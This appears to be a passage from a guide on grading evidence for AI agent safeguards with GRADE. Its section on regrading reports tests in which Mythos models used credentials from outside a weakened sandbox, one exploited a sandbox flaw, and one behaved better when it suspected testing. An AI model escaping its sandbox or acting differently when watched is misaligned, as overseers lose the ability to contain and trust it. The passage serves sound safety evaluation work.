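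When two panels that saw different selections of files both rated a capability, they chose exactly the same rating 84% of the time. But judges were supposed to abstain if the relevant code might be in a file they had not seen, and an abstention on an essential capability could lower the agent's reported level. The typical selection included 11 files from a folder of more than 130. Whenever an essential capability went unrated, the missing material was in the project but not in the selection.

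Some capabilities also had low kappa for the same reason as the 20 invented claims. For whether someone else can run the agent, 74 of 80 ratings were a 2, so chance-corrected agreement was only 0.50, although no rating was low enough to affect an agent's level. Raters really did disagree about whether the agent reports its failures, and specific agreement that an agent fell short was only 0.25.

The results are probably too favourable to the scheme. All the judges were Claude models working from the same prompt, so they may share the same mistakes, and no people rated the projects for comparison. The authors work at the company Algen.AI and developed AgentStripes themselves. They revised its rules after seeing results from these 30 projects.

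Even so, the contrast between the two rows should worry anyone who plans to grade agent evidence. Two graders who work from the same set of studies may agree almost perfectly, while a second team with a different set reaches other conclusions. Most of the medical studies of agreement also gave their graders the same evidence, so they don't measure this source of disagreement.

### A procedure for double grading

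Hartling and colleagues recommend that at least two people grade the evidence independently, report how often they agreed and explain their decisions. For agent safeguards, a panel could do it like this:

1. Write down the rules before anyone grades. They should cover the threshold for each claim, the starting levels, the number of flaws that make a study high risk, which outcomes are surrogates, and how many levels each problem costs. They should also specify how to label a claim with no evidence at all.
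2. Practise on two or three claims that are not part of the review, and rewrite any rule that the graders read differently.
3. Choose a second grader from outside the team, ideally someone who didn't help write the rules. Colleagues may share habits that they don't notice.
4. Check the search as well as the grading. For a few claims, the second grader looks for studies independently, without seeing the first grader's list.
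5. Grade separately, and record every reason for rating down as well as the final level. Two graders can both arrive at "low" for entirely different reasons. Šuster and colleagues cite a median of 30 minutes per outcome for experienced reviewers, so 20 claims would take each grader about ten hours.
6. Save the separate ratings before any discussion, and publish them with the final ones.
7. Report the full table of who chose which level, with raw agreement and specific agreement for each level. Add kappa and its interval if there are enough claims, but don't use it as a pass mark.
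8. Sort each disagreement by whether it concerns facts, rules or the question. Check facts in the source. If a rule is unclear, settle it and apply it to every claim, including those on which the graders agreed. If the claim itself is ambiguous, split it in two.
9. Ask a third person to decide what remains, or print both ratings with the reason for each.

In the invented example of 20 claims, the graders disagree on two. One is that a list of permitted websites reduces successful attacks. Grader A rates it moderate, and grader B rates it very low because the test seems to have no comparison group. A shows B the comparison in an appendix, and B changes the rating to moderate.

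The other claim is that human approval reduces wrong payments. Both graders started the evidence at high and took off one level for imprecision. A took off two more because the test used a simulated office, while B took off none for that. They then agreed on a rule to take off one level for a simulation when the safeguard depends on how people behave, so the evidence is rated low.

They then apply the new rule to the 17 claims that both graders had rated very low. Three of these also relied on simulated approval, and A had taken off two levels for it each time. B had reached the same rating by counting a missing confidence interval twice. Correcting both mistakes raises the three claims to low, even though the graders had agreed on all of them.

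## Deciding how strongly to recommend when certainty is low

After rating the evidence, a panel still has to recommend what people should do. Evidence about agents will often be rated low or very low, and the panel can't always wait for better evidence, because companies already run agents and have to configure them somehow.

### From a rating to a recommendation

In GRADE, a strong recommendation is one that all or almost all informed people would follow, so a government can usually adopt it as policy. Most informed people would also follow a conditional recommendation, but a substantial number would not. The strength of a recommendation therefore depends partly on how many people it suits. These definitions appear in many guidelines, including the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*.

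Andrews, Schünemann and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE guidelines*, group the considerations under four headings. The agent questions in the table are additions.

| Consideration | Medical example | Question about an agent safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of benefits and harms | Aspirin after a heart attack prevents deaths and has few side effects | Does approval prevent enough wrong payments to justify the delay? |
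| Certainty of evidence | Many good trials support inhaled steroids for asthma | Has anyone compared agents with and without it? |
| Values, and how much they vary | Nearly all young patients with lymphoma want chemotherapy, but some older ones don't | Would a bank and a games studio accept the same delay? |
| Cost | Aspirin is cheap, and some alternatives are not | Could a company with ten employees afford it? |

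Feasibility and cost can change the advice from place to place. Andrews and colleagues note that a year's supply of an expensive drug may cost as much as the salary of one nurse in the United States or 20 nurses in China. An approval step has a similar problem, since a small company may have nobody available to give approval at night.

Panels should also state the relative weights they assumed for different outcomes. One panel on blood-clot prevention said it counted one stroke as equal to three serious stomach or bowel bleeds. A panel on AI agents could state that it counts one wrongly deleted customer record as equal to three hours of delay. A company that disagrees could then redo the calculation with its own weights.

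When certainty is low, panels normally make a conditional recommendation, because people's choices then depend more on their attitude to risk. In the 1990s, observational studies suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease, and equally weak evidence suggested that it caused breast cancer. Doctors read the panels' advice as strong, and many urged their patients to take the hormones. Randomised trials later found no protection for the heart, at least in women well past menopause, and confirmed the cancer risk. A conditional recommendation would have given a cautious woman good reason to decline.

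### Five exceptions

Andrews and colleagues describe five situations in which a panel may make a strong recommendation even when the evidence has low or very low certainty. In each, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence showed the recommendation was wrong. The AI agent examples below are invented.

| Situation | Medical example | Possible agent case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A life is at risk, and weak evidence suggests a benefit | Give plasma or vitamin K to a patient on warfarin with bleeding in the brain | An agent is attacking a hospital's network. Shut down every other copy of it, although nobody knows whether that will limit the damage |
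| 2. The benefit is uncertain, but the harm or cost is certain | Don't scan healthy people from head to toe for cancer | Don't make a person approve every file an agent reads |
| 3. Two options seem equally good on weak evidence, and one is clearly less harmful or costly | Treat an early stomach lymphoma with antibiotics before radiation or surgery | Use fixed rule checks before paying for a second model that seems to catch the same errors |
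| 4. Two options are equally good on strong evidence, and weak evidence suggests that one does harm | Avoid certain blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Don't give a reporting agent write access if it does its job as well with a read-only copy |
| 5. The benefit is modest, and weak evidence suggests a catastrophic harm | Don't give testosterone to men with prostate cancer | Don't connect hacking tests to the live internet to make them slightly more realistic |

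Only the first situation lets a panel strongly recommend a measure mainly because it might work. This could limit agent guidance, which consists largely of measures to add, but many safeguards amount to withholding something from the agent. "Restrict the agent to a read-only copy" and "don't give the agent write access" are the same advice. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers with a table by Guyatt, allows either wording when a panel compares two options.

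What the panel knows about the benefits of access matters more than the wording. If tests show that a reporting agent does equally well without write access, the panel can strongly recommend against granting it. If a coding agent finishes far fewer tasks without write access, the case doesn't fit situation 4, so the panel would normally make its recommendation against access conditional.

Situations 1 and 5 are easy to stretch, because people can describe almost any failure of a capable agent as potentially catastrophic. Andrews and colleagues (2013) limit situation 5 to treatments with modest benefits, whereas the MAGICapp table lets the size of the benefit vary. Under the looser version, a panel could strongly recommend against almost any useful agent because of a speculative harm. The 2013 version is safer to use for recommendations about agents, and a panel that uses it should also write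 down how the catastrophe would happen.

### How often panels go beyond the exceptions

*World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (Alexander et al., 2014) examined 43 WHO guidelines that used GRADE. Of their 289 strong recommendations, 160 (55%) were based on evidence of low or very low certainty.

Alexander, Brito and colleagues, in *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, then sorted the 160:

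- 25 fitted one of the five situations.
- 33 had better evidence than the panel's rating suggested.
- 29 were good practice statements, meaning advice too obvious to need grading.
- 73 should have been conditional.

Later counts vary widely. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023) examined Irish national guidelines in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, and Yao and colleagues examined American ones. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* compares guidelines on traditional Chinese medicine with a set that used GRADE.

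| Guidelines | Strong recommendations with low or very low certainty | Fitted one of the five situations |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | 160 | 25 (16%) |
| American heart disease | 232 | 26 (11%) |
| American cancer | 122 | 40 (33%) |
| Irish national | 78 | 55 (71%) |
| GRADE comparison set | 104 | 91 (88%) |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 504 | 19 (4%) |

Differences between the guidelines explain part of this range. Half of the Irish ones dealt with emergencies, where lives are often at risk. But none of the Irish guidelines named the situation that each recommendation fitted, so reviewers had to decide for themselves, and a lenient reviewer could see a threat to life in much of medicine. A panel on agents could save its readers this guesswork by stating the situation beside each recommendation.

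Most of the 23 Irish recommendations that fitted none of the situations were about procedure, such as which organisation should take charge of a process. Agent guidance contains plenty of similar advice, and it makes little sense to grade such advice as if it were a treatment.

### Why panels do it

Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic warn in *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?* that strong advice on weak evidence often leads to harm. Hormone replacement therapy is one example and the antiarrhythmic drugs are another. In both cases, doctors acted firmly on a plausible argument.

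In *Clinical practice and public health guidelines* (Alexander, 2015), 13 people who had worked on WHO guidelines explained their decisions about how strongly to recommend. Several feared that governments would ignore anything less than a strong recommendation. One thought a conditional recommendation "isn't worth the paper it is written on", and another expected ministries with tight budgets to reject weak ones. Others mentioned political pressure, or the awkwardness of downgrading a treatment that doctors had used for 15 or 20 years.

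Panels have some reason to fear that their conditional recommendations will be ignored. Chong and colleagues cite research showing that countries adopt WHO's strong recommendations more often than its conditional ones. But if panels label everything strong to get attention, a ministry that can afford only half the list can't tell which half to choose. A security team with a long list of agent controls has the same problem.

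Some panel members were much more confident than their ratings implied. One panel strongly recommended the drug isoniazid for children with HIV whose relatives had tuberculosis, but rated the evidence very low because nobody had run trials in such children. Trials in adults existed, and a panel member agreed in the interview that these justified moderate certainty, so the panel should have raised its rating. Graders of agent evidence could make the same mistake by ignoring a good test because it used a different company's agent.

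The most persuasive reason was that some measures cost little and do almost no harm. A panel had only weak evidence for massaging the uterus to treat bleeding after childbirth, but strongly recommended it because it is free and causes little discomfort. This recommendation doesn't clearly fit any of the five situations, but it seems to meet the test behind them, since a panel would have little to regret if massage turned out to be useless.

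Some recent guidelines allow strong recommendations when certainty is low. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests* (Fainardi et al., 2026) accepts them when the expected benefits clearly outweigh the harms and burdens. The Spanish guideline *Therapeutic management of axial spondyloarthritis* also accepts them for "widely accepted standards of care". The second reason is much weaker, because a widely accepted standard can be wrong. It would also let agent guidance strongly recommend any customary computer security practice.

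### Advice too obvious to grade

Nobody needs a trial to show that clinics should stock basic painkillers. GRADE lets panels issue such advice as an ungraded good practice statement if it meets five conditions:

1. The statement is clear and tells people what to do.
2. People would otherwise fail to do it.
3. Following it would do much more good than harm, counting all the consequences.
4. Collecting the evidence would be a poor use of the panel's time.
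5. The panel explains its reasoning, including the indirect evidence it relies on.

*Guideline panels should seldom make good practice statements* (Guyatt, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2016) states the view of GRADE's developers in its title. The GRADE Working Group (2019) adds that if the opposite advice would be absurd, the statement is probably unnecessary and dilutes the rest of the guideline. A good practice statement is therefore useful only when its advice needs no study to support it and some people don't already follow it.

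The US agencies advise giving agents instructions that clearly define the task's scope. This advice nearly fails this test, because nobody would recommend unclear instructions. Advice to list the systems the agent must not touch would be more useful, because people often forget to.

Left to themselves, writers of agent guidance might treat most of their advice as good practice statements. Dewidar, Lotfi and colleagues (2022, results circulated by HIFA) examined 3,726 pieces of advice in covid-19 guidelines and judged that 2,375 (64%) qualified as good practice statements. The guidelines' developers had labelled only 27 that way. Like agent safety, covid-19 was a new problem with little direct evidence and great demand for advice.

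Agent safeguards are often quick to test, so the fourth condition should exclude many of them from this category. Least privilege may also fail the third condition for some agents. The benefits of narrow access may clearly outweigh the drawbacks for a reporting agent, but a coding agent may need wide access to be useful.

Other advice doesn't depend on effectiveness. *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, a critique that proposes replacing the category, gives the example of women's right to information about contraception. The advice to tell customers when they are dealing with an agent is similar, because it rests largely on what a company owes its customers. A panel should label such advice as an ethical judgment so that readers don't look for a study behind it.

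*GRADE guidance update on developing good practice statements* (2026) acknowledges that panels still find these statements hard to use. The *ARDS Clinical Practice Guideline 2021*, on acute respiratory failure, has another label that would suit agent safety guidance well. When the evidence was insufficient and the advice didn't qualify as a good practice statement, its panel could describe what doctors currently do, under a heading that made clear this was not a recommendation. Much of the material in IMDA's case studies could go under such a heading.

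### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

A company that reads "conditional recommendation, very low certainty" still has to choose. A simple rule is to adopt a safeguard if

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the safeguard works, H is the expected harm it would prevent if it does, and C is its cost. H already allows for the chance that the harm never happens. For example, a 4% yearly chance of losing $500,000 is an expected harm of $20,000 a year.

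Suppose a company is considering two safeguards, and the evidence for both has very low certainty. One is an instruction telling the agent to back up data before deleting it, and the company can remove that instruction at any time. The other is a team of reviewers who must approve every payment and deletion.

| | Backup instruction | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost a year (C) | $2,000 | $150,000 |
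| Harm prevented a year if it works (H) | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Chance that it works (p) | 30% | 30% |
| Expected benefit (p × H) | $6,000 | $120,000 |
| Chance needed to break even (C ÷ H) | 10% | 37.5% |
| Decision | Adopt | Don't adopt yet |

The company adopts one safeguard and not the other, although both have the same chance of working. If the instruction proves useless after three months, the company removes it and has lost about $500. Hiring reviewers is harder to undo because the company may later have to dismiss them. The costs of hiring and possible dismissal belong in C.

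With a very low rating, p could be 5%, 30% or 60%. The break-even chance helps because the company only has to judge whether p is likely to be above it. Many people would accept that a backup instruction has at least a 10% chance of working, but whether approval has a 37.5% chance is much more debatable.

The rule also helps decide which safeguard to test first. If a test could settle whether approval works, there would be a 30% chance that the result would lead the company to hire the reviewers, for a gain of $250,000 a year. The test is therefore worth up to $75,000 for the first year alone. A perfect test of the backup instruction is worth only $1,400, because the company would adopt the instruction anyway and could save at most its small cost. So it makes sense to adopt the backup instruction now and spend the research budget on testing approval.

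Safeguards can also do harm, as the antiarrhythmic drugs did. Suppose there is a 10% chance that staff, trusting the backups, become careless and cause an extra $40,000 of damage. That reduces the instruction's expected benefit by $4,000, to $2,000, which equals its cost.

Expected-value calculations are unreliable for extreme harms. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing a $10 billion disaster is worth $10,000, but if the chance is really one in 100 million, it is worth $100. With very low certainty evidence, nobody can tell which probability is right, so anyone could justify a safeguard by choosing a high enough one. A panel that relies on such a calculation should publish its inputs and show how changing them affects the result.

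A panel can choose the strength of its advice by applying the rule to different organisations. With a 30% chance of working, the backup instruction is worthwhile for any company with more than about $6,700 a year of preventable harm. A company whose agent only drafts emails has less at stake and should skip it. The panel could therefore make a conditional recommendation for all companies. If it wrote only for companies whose agents can delete live customer data, nearly all of them might benefit, which would better support a strong recommendation. Under GRADE, the panel would still need to explain why it made an exception and recommended the instruction strongly despite very low certainty.

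### The dispute over acting on thin evidence

Governments face the same choice on a larger scale, known as the evidence dilemma. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute.

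Advice is hard to withdraw once people are used to it, as shown by the WHO panel members who could not bring themselves to downgrade a familiar treatment. But waiting may not resolve the uncertainty, because the technology keeps changing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of a stable scientific consensus to the pace of change. It also separates problems that experts don't know how to solve from those where experts agree on the remedy but organisations haven't carried it out properly. More research on effectiveness would do little for the second group.

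*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) calls for policy that is informed by scientific understanding and speeds up the production of evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is irreplaceable, but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that calls for evidence-based policy helped delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, and protected those industries. They want regulators to begin by making it easier to identify, study and debate AI risks, and propose 15 goals for doing so.

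The tobacco and fossil fuel cases show that companies can misuse a demand for evidence. They don't show how often early action is right, because people remember the warnings that came true. Hormone replacement therapy is an example of acting too early. But Casper and colleagues would start by gathering evidence, which Bommasani and colleagues also want. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, with Casper and colleagues more worried about what happens if governments wait.

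Suppose a framework recommends that a person approve irreversible changes to a database, and the only evidence is a few engineers' reports. Each position suggests a different note beside the recommendation:

| Position | Possible note |
|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | "Very low certainty. Waiting risks permanent loss of data, and acting now risks fixing a useless step in place. Review in six months." |
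| Bommasani and colleagues | "Very low certainty: three engineers' reports. A randomised test on a copy of a database would give better evidence." |
| Casper and colleagues | "Very low certainty, which is not a reason to ignore the risk. Companies should record wrongful deletions and let outside researchers study them." |

A framework could include all three, since they don't contradict each other. Deciding what to make compulsory is harder. Requiring every company to hire reviewers would cost a lot and might bring no benefit, and companies that had built their work around the reviewers might keep them even after a test found no benefit. Requiring companies to log deletions and report wrongful ones would usually cost much less, and it would help show whether approval is worth paying for.

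## Keeping grades current as models change

A panel can grade the evidence on a safeguard correctly and still have the wrong grade a few months later. This happened with covid-19 antibody drugs. Guyatt and colleagues describe how the World Health Organization recommended them based on trials, then reversed its advice after laboratory tests on the omicron variant, without any trials in patients infected with omicron.

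The trials still showed that the drugs saved lives among people with the earlier variants, but doctors no longer saw those patients. A grade can therefore fall because the question has changed, even if every study behind it was sound.

The treatment can change too. Early continuous glucose monitors for people with diabetes lasted a few days, but newer ones last for weeks or months, and some are linked to an insulin pump. Guideline panels have alternated between excluding studies of obsolete monitors and including them at lower certainty. The comparison can also go out of date. Of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, seven began enrolling patients into a control group after another study had shown that a better treatment existed. As developers build more protection into their agents, tests that compare a checker with an unprotected agent will go out of date in the same way.

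Graders can compare results across model versions when studies cover both the old and the new, but if all the studies used the old version, they can only judge from the mechanism whether the effect will carry over. For a panel on agents, a small test on a new model may therefore be more useful than another large test on the old one.

### Two releases, five months apart

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, followed by version 5.1 and then 5.2 in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agent. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

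Suppose a panel had tested an extra access control with Mythos 5, found that it stopped 95% of these violations, and graded the claim that the control prevents at least 50 violations per 1,000 scenarios. The control and the 95% figure are invented, but the violation rates come from Anthropic.

| Per 1,000 scenarios | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Violations without the control | 390 | 31 |
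| Violations prevented by the control | About 370 | About 29 |
| Does it prevent at least 50? | Yes | No |

The control works equally well with both models, but with Mythos 5.2 there are fewer than 50 violations to prevent. A panel that had recorded the relative effect and the baseline rate could redo this calculation in minutes, but its readers could do so only if it had published those figures and not just a grade of "high certainty".

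The panel shouldn't drop the control based on these figures. They come from a weakened sandbox, so they don't show how often either model would break out in normal use. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may reflect behaviour that improved only in tests.

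Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding security flaws. It rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities in a test, compared with 81.3% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. An engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the results of version 5.1 in scans for bugs. So the new model seems less likely to try to leave a sandbox but more able to find a way out. Because of that greater ability, evidence that a sandbox held against earlier models is less direct for the new model.

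Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rated low in severity. Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew were false. A safeguard that relies on an agent's own account of its actions might have deserved a lower grade with that version, even if newer models generally behave better.

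### Which claims depend on the model

Some claims about safeguards would survive almost any change of model, and others might not survive the next one.

| Claim | What it depends on | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| An agent cannot alter a database through a read-only account | The software | Keep the grade and check the account's settings |
| A sandbox keeps the agent in | The software, and the model's skill at finding flaws | Rate down until someone has tested the sandbox against the new model |
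| Telling the agent not to use outside credentials prevents it from doing so | The model | Rate down until someone has repeated the test |
| A second model catches dangerous actions | Both models | Repeat the test if either model changes |
| Human reviewers catch wrong payments | The reviewers, and how clearly the agent presents its requests | Keep the grade for now and check a sample of approvals |

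The software around a model also needs checking, even when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces the internet access in all four incidents to a misconfiguration, in tests built by the same partner. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A panel that rechecked its claims only when a new model came out could easily have missed this fault, because it was in the tests' internet connection.

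Anthropic did not find the January incident until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of tests that also had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. The lack of known incidents is therefore a weak reason to leave a grade unchanged unless someone has searched thoroughly.

A model's name may not be enough to identify what testers studied. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When Fable blocks a request on cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. An agent that officially runs on Fable 5.2 may therefore use Opus 4.8 for some steps.

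Safeguards also change between versions. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. If that is right, most of the extra requests Fable 5.1 blocked were false alarms. Either way, an estimate of how often Fable 5.1 interrupted legitimate work does not apply to Fable 5.2.

The documents that graders rely on can change within days. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a report on the models' abilities and safety, on 9 June. In corrections dated 11 June, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. Anyone who copied those figures before the corrections would have attributed them to Mythos instead of Fable.

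### Whether better grades last longer

Rechecking only the low grades would make sense for a panel with little time if high grades were much more likely to hold up. Medical researchers have tested whether they are.

Gartlehner and colleagues, whose figures on agreement between graders appear above, took 50 bodies of evidence that had been graded high in Cochrane reviews, each with more than eight randomised trials. They then pooled only the earliest trials, for example the first four and then the first six, to create 160 partial bodies of evidence. Reviewers graded these without seeing the final results. An early estimate counted as stable if the final one was similar in size and had the same statistical significance.

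In a separate survey, people who write and use systematic reviews expected at least 86% of high-graded estimates to remain stable. Gartlehner and colleagues found that 71% to 76% did, depending on how similar in size the two estimates had to be. Survey respondents expected no more than 33% of the lowest-graded estimates to remain stable, but 54% did even under the strictest definition. Only the moderate grade matched expectations under every definition.

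To measure how well the grades separated stable estimates from unstable ones, the researchers used a concordance index. It considers every possible pair of one stable and one unstable estimate. A pair is concordant if the stable estimate had the better grade, and tied if both had the same grade:

C = (concordant pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two estimates turn out to be stable, one graded high and one low, and two turn out to be unstable, one graded moderate and one low. Pairing each stable estimate with each unstable one gives four pairs. The high-graded stable estimate has a higher grade than both unstable ones, so two pairs are concordant. The low-graded stable estimate has a lower grade than the moderate one and ties with the low one, and the tie counts as half. The index is (2 + ½) / 4, or about 0.63. Perfect grading would score 1, and random grading would score about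 0.5.

The actual index was between 0.56 and 0.58, so the grades did little better than chance. This is partly because four grade levels produce many ties. With this study's distribution of grades, about three in ten pairs would tie. But excluding ties would raise the index only to about 0.6.

Gartlehner and colleagues conclude that many of the low grades were too strict. They may be right, but their method made that finding likely. The sample included only bodies of evidence that later earned a high grade, which excluded topics where later trials kept disagreeing. The final estimates also included the early trials, so some stability was inevitable. A conference abstract of the research, *The predictive validity of GRADE for the stability of effect estimates*, still describes GRADE as a suitable way to tell readers about uncertainty.

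Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence*, compared the original and updated versions of 207 Cochrane reviews, a sample without that selection. Evidence that began at low or very low had 2.1 times the odds of moving to the other half of the scale (95% interval 1.2 to 4.1) compared with evidence that began at moderate or high. Nine of the 39 reviews that started at very low rose to moderate or high, and no review fell from moderate or high to very low.

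This is fairly weak evidence that high grades last longer. The test behind the 2.1 compares the number of reviews that moved up with the number that moved down, without adjusting for how many started in each half. A change of grade also doesn't mean the original result was wrong, because more trials can raise certainty simply by narrowing the confidence interval.

Effect sizes hardly differed between versions of the reviews. Djulbegovic and colleagues divided one version's odds ratio by the other's, so a result of 1 would mean no change. The average was 1.02 both for evidence whose grade rose and for evidence whose grade fell. But only 16 reviews with usable figures fell, and their interval ran from 0.44 to 2.37, so large changes could have gone unnoticed. In 71 cases the update added just one trial, but excluding small updates did not change the conclusion.

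In a later paper, *What is the probability that higher vs lower quality of evidence represents true effects estimates?*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues examined 150 pairs of original and updated analyses and found a clearer pattern. The probability that an estimate stayed within 10% of its original value fell by about 20% with each step down in grade. With a 5% margin, the differences between grades were less clear, but high-graded estimates still had a 53% chance of staying within it, compared with 25% for the rest. The researchers call the stable estimates potentially "true", although an estimate can also be stable because every trial has the same flaw.

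The studies suggest that a high grade is modest evidence that a result will hold up, and that a low grade is a poor reason to assume a result is wrong. But they examined what happens when researchers run more trials of the same treatment, not what happens when the virus or the AI model changes. If a safeguard earned a high grade in tests with Mythos 5, that grade is weak evidence that the safeguard will still work if Mythos 5.2 behaves differently. A panel should decide how soon to recheck a claim mainly by how much the claim depends on the model, and secondarily by its grade.

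### Living guidelines

Medical panels used to revise a whole guideline every few years. In a living guideline, they keep searching for new studies and update individual recommendations when the evidence changes. The World Health Organization's guideline on covid-19 drugs worked this way, which helped the organization reverse its advice on antibodies without rewriting the rest.

A living guideline needs criteria for regrading, or the panel would have to reopen a recommendation after every new paper. Gartlehner and colleagues adapted their definition of stability from a method for detecting when a systematic review needs an update, which looks for a change in statistical significance or a substantial change in the size of the effect. They ignored changes in significance when both p-values were between 0.04 and 0.06, because crossing the conventional 0.05 threshold by so little means almost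 nothing. A panel on agents could similarly regrade a claim when a new study moves the estimate well past the chosen threshold, and record studies that move it slightly without regrading.

The warning about the antibodies came from laboratory work on a new variant, so a search for new trials alone would have missed it. For agents, similar warnings will often appear in release notes, lists of corrections and incident reports, so someone on the panel has to read these as well as research papers.

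The panel should also choose its trigger points in advance. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's tests, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company does not make clear what result would have crossed its next threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that this did not cross the threshold, but worries that a model could become dangerous through a series of modest increases without anyone noticing when it happened.

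Panels that compare each model only with the one before it can miss gradual increases in harm. If each of five releases raises the rate of some harm by 15%, no single increase looks alarming, yet the rate has roughly doubled. Panels should compare each new model with the version used in the studies behind the grade.

### Automated grading

Frequent regrading takes a lot of work, but software might be able to do some of it. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, an official tool that the GRADE Working Group is developing. The developers turned GRADE's guidance into decision rules for each reason to rate evidence up or down, and had GRADE experts check the rules. They have built a first version and are evaluating its rules and interface. They still have to seek the group's formal approval, and plan to add generative AI features later.

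Explicit rules should reduce some of the disagreement between graders, since the tool would apply the same cut-off every time. They would also make it easy to rerun a rating after a new study. However, people would still have to choose some inputs, such as the threshold for an important effect.

In *Efficiency must not compromise trustworthiness in rating certainty and formulating recommendations*, Wu, Guyatt and Yao (2025) say that AI-assisted grading should follow the principles of Core GRADE. In a piece for an international conference on evidence-based health care, Guyatt added that AI should justify all its key decisions so that a person can check them. He expected AI to make rating certainty much faster, but thought it was still far from able to weigh values, costs and fairness to reach a recommendation.

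Models are improving quickly, so that last judgment may not hold for long. Even if a model becomes an excellent grader, the people affected by a recommendation should still have a say in how to weigh its consequences.

Automation also does little when the question changes. A rule-based rater run on the antibody trials before and after omicron appeared would presumably have given the same rating both times, because the trials were the same. A person or another system would first have had to notice the new variant and change the question. For agents, a useful tool would track which model each study tested and raise an alert when companies switch to another.

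### A procedure for regrading

A panel can prepare for most of this on the day it publishes a grade:

1. **Date the grade and its sources.** Keep a copy of each document, since companies correct them.
2. **Name what the testers used.** Record the model's exact version, any fallback model, the safeguards that were on, the tools and permissions, and the month of the test.
3. **Mark what the claim depends on.** This may be the software, the model, people, or a combination.
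4. **List the events that force a regrade.** Give each one a number where possible, such as "the violation rate doubles".
5. **Set an expiry date.** Someone must check the grade by then, even if no listed event has occurred.
6. **Recheck only the affected parts.** A new model usually requires another look at indirectness, but the old studies' risk of bias is the same as before.
7. **Keep the old grade on record.** Show when it changed and why, so that readers can tell a new study from a new model.

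Companies already do some of this in their own reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks its argument into numbered claims and has sections on the dates and models that the company's reports cover. One of its listed limitations is that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models get larger, which is a good reason for a panel not to assume that a steady trend will continue until the next review.

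The table suggests some events for step 4.

| Event | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| The agent gets a new model, or the provider changes the fallback model | Every claim that depends on the model |
| Someone changes the tools, permissions or network settings | Every claim that depends on the software |
| A new study moves the estimate past the threshold | The whole rating |
| The safeguard fails in real use | Whether the company set it up as in the studies, then the whole rating |
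| Someone finds a fault in a test | Every claim that relies on that test |
| Attackers start using a new method | Claims about attacks, but usually not claims about accidents |

When a new model comes out, the panel may be able to ask for 100 runs of the same test instead of repeating the original study. If the old model broke the rules in 39% of runs and the new one does so in 3 of 100, the new rate is probably between 1% and 8.5%, so behaviour in the test has clearly changed. Small tests are much worse at detecting smaller changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3.1% to 6.2%, testers would need about 720 runs of each model.

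Expiry dates should reflect how often models change. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos in five months, so an annual review would be too slow for a claim about how that model behaves. Three months seems reasonable for claims that depend mainly on the model, and a year for claims that depend mainly on software with stable settings. These periods are rough judgments, and a panel should shorten them if it keeps finding changes in its checks.

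Companies should keep a safeguard on when its grade expires. The panel can keep the recommendation and mark its certainty as "expired", with the date of the last test, until someone checks it. A full entry for a hypothetical agent might read: "Moderate certainty, graded 5 December 2026. Tested with version 3 of the model, rule checks on, no internet access. Regrade after any change of model or permissions. Expires 5 March 2027."

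## Three recommendations graded from start to finish

Three common recommendations are to give an agent only the permissions its task needs, to require a person's approval before irreversible actions, and to screen incoming content for planted instructions. The evidence for restricted permissions is mainly reasoning about how they work, while approval is supported by indirect evidence about people and screening by benchmark tests. The ratings below are this reference's own illustration, based on a few sources for each claim rather than a systematic review.

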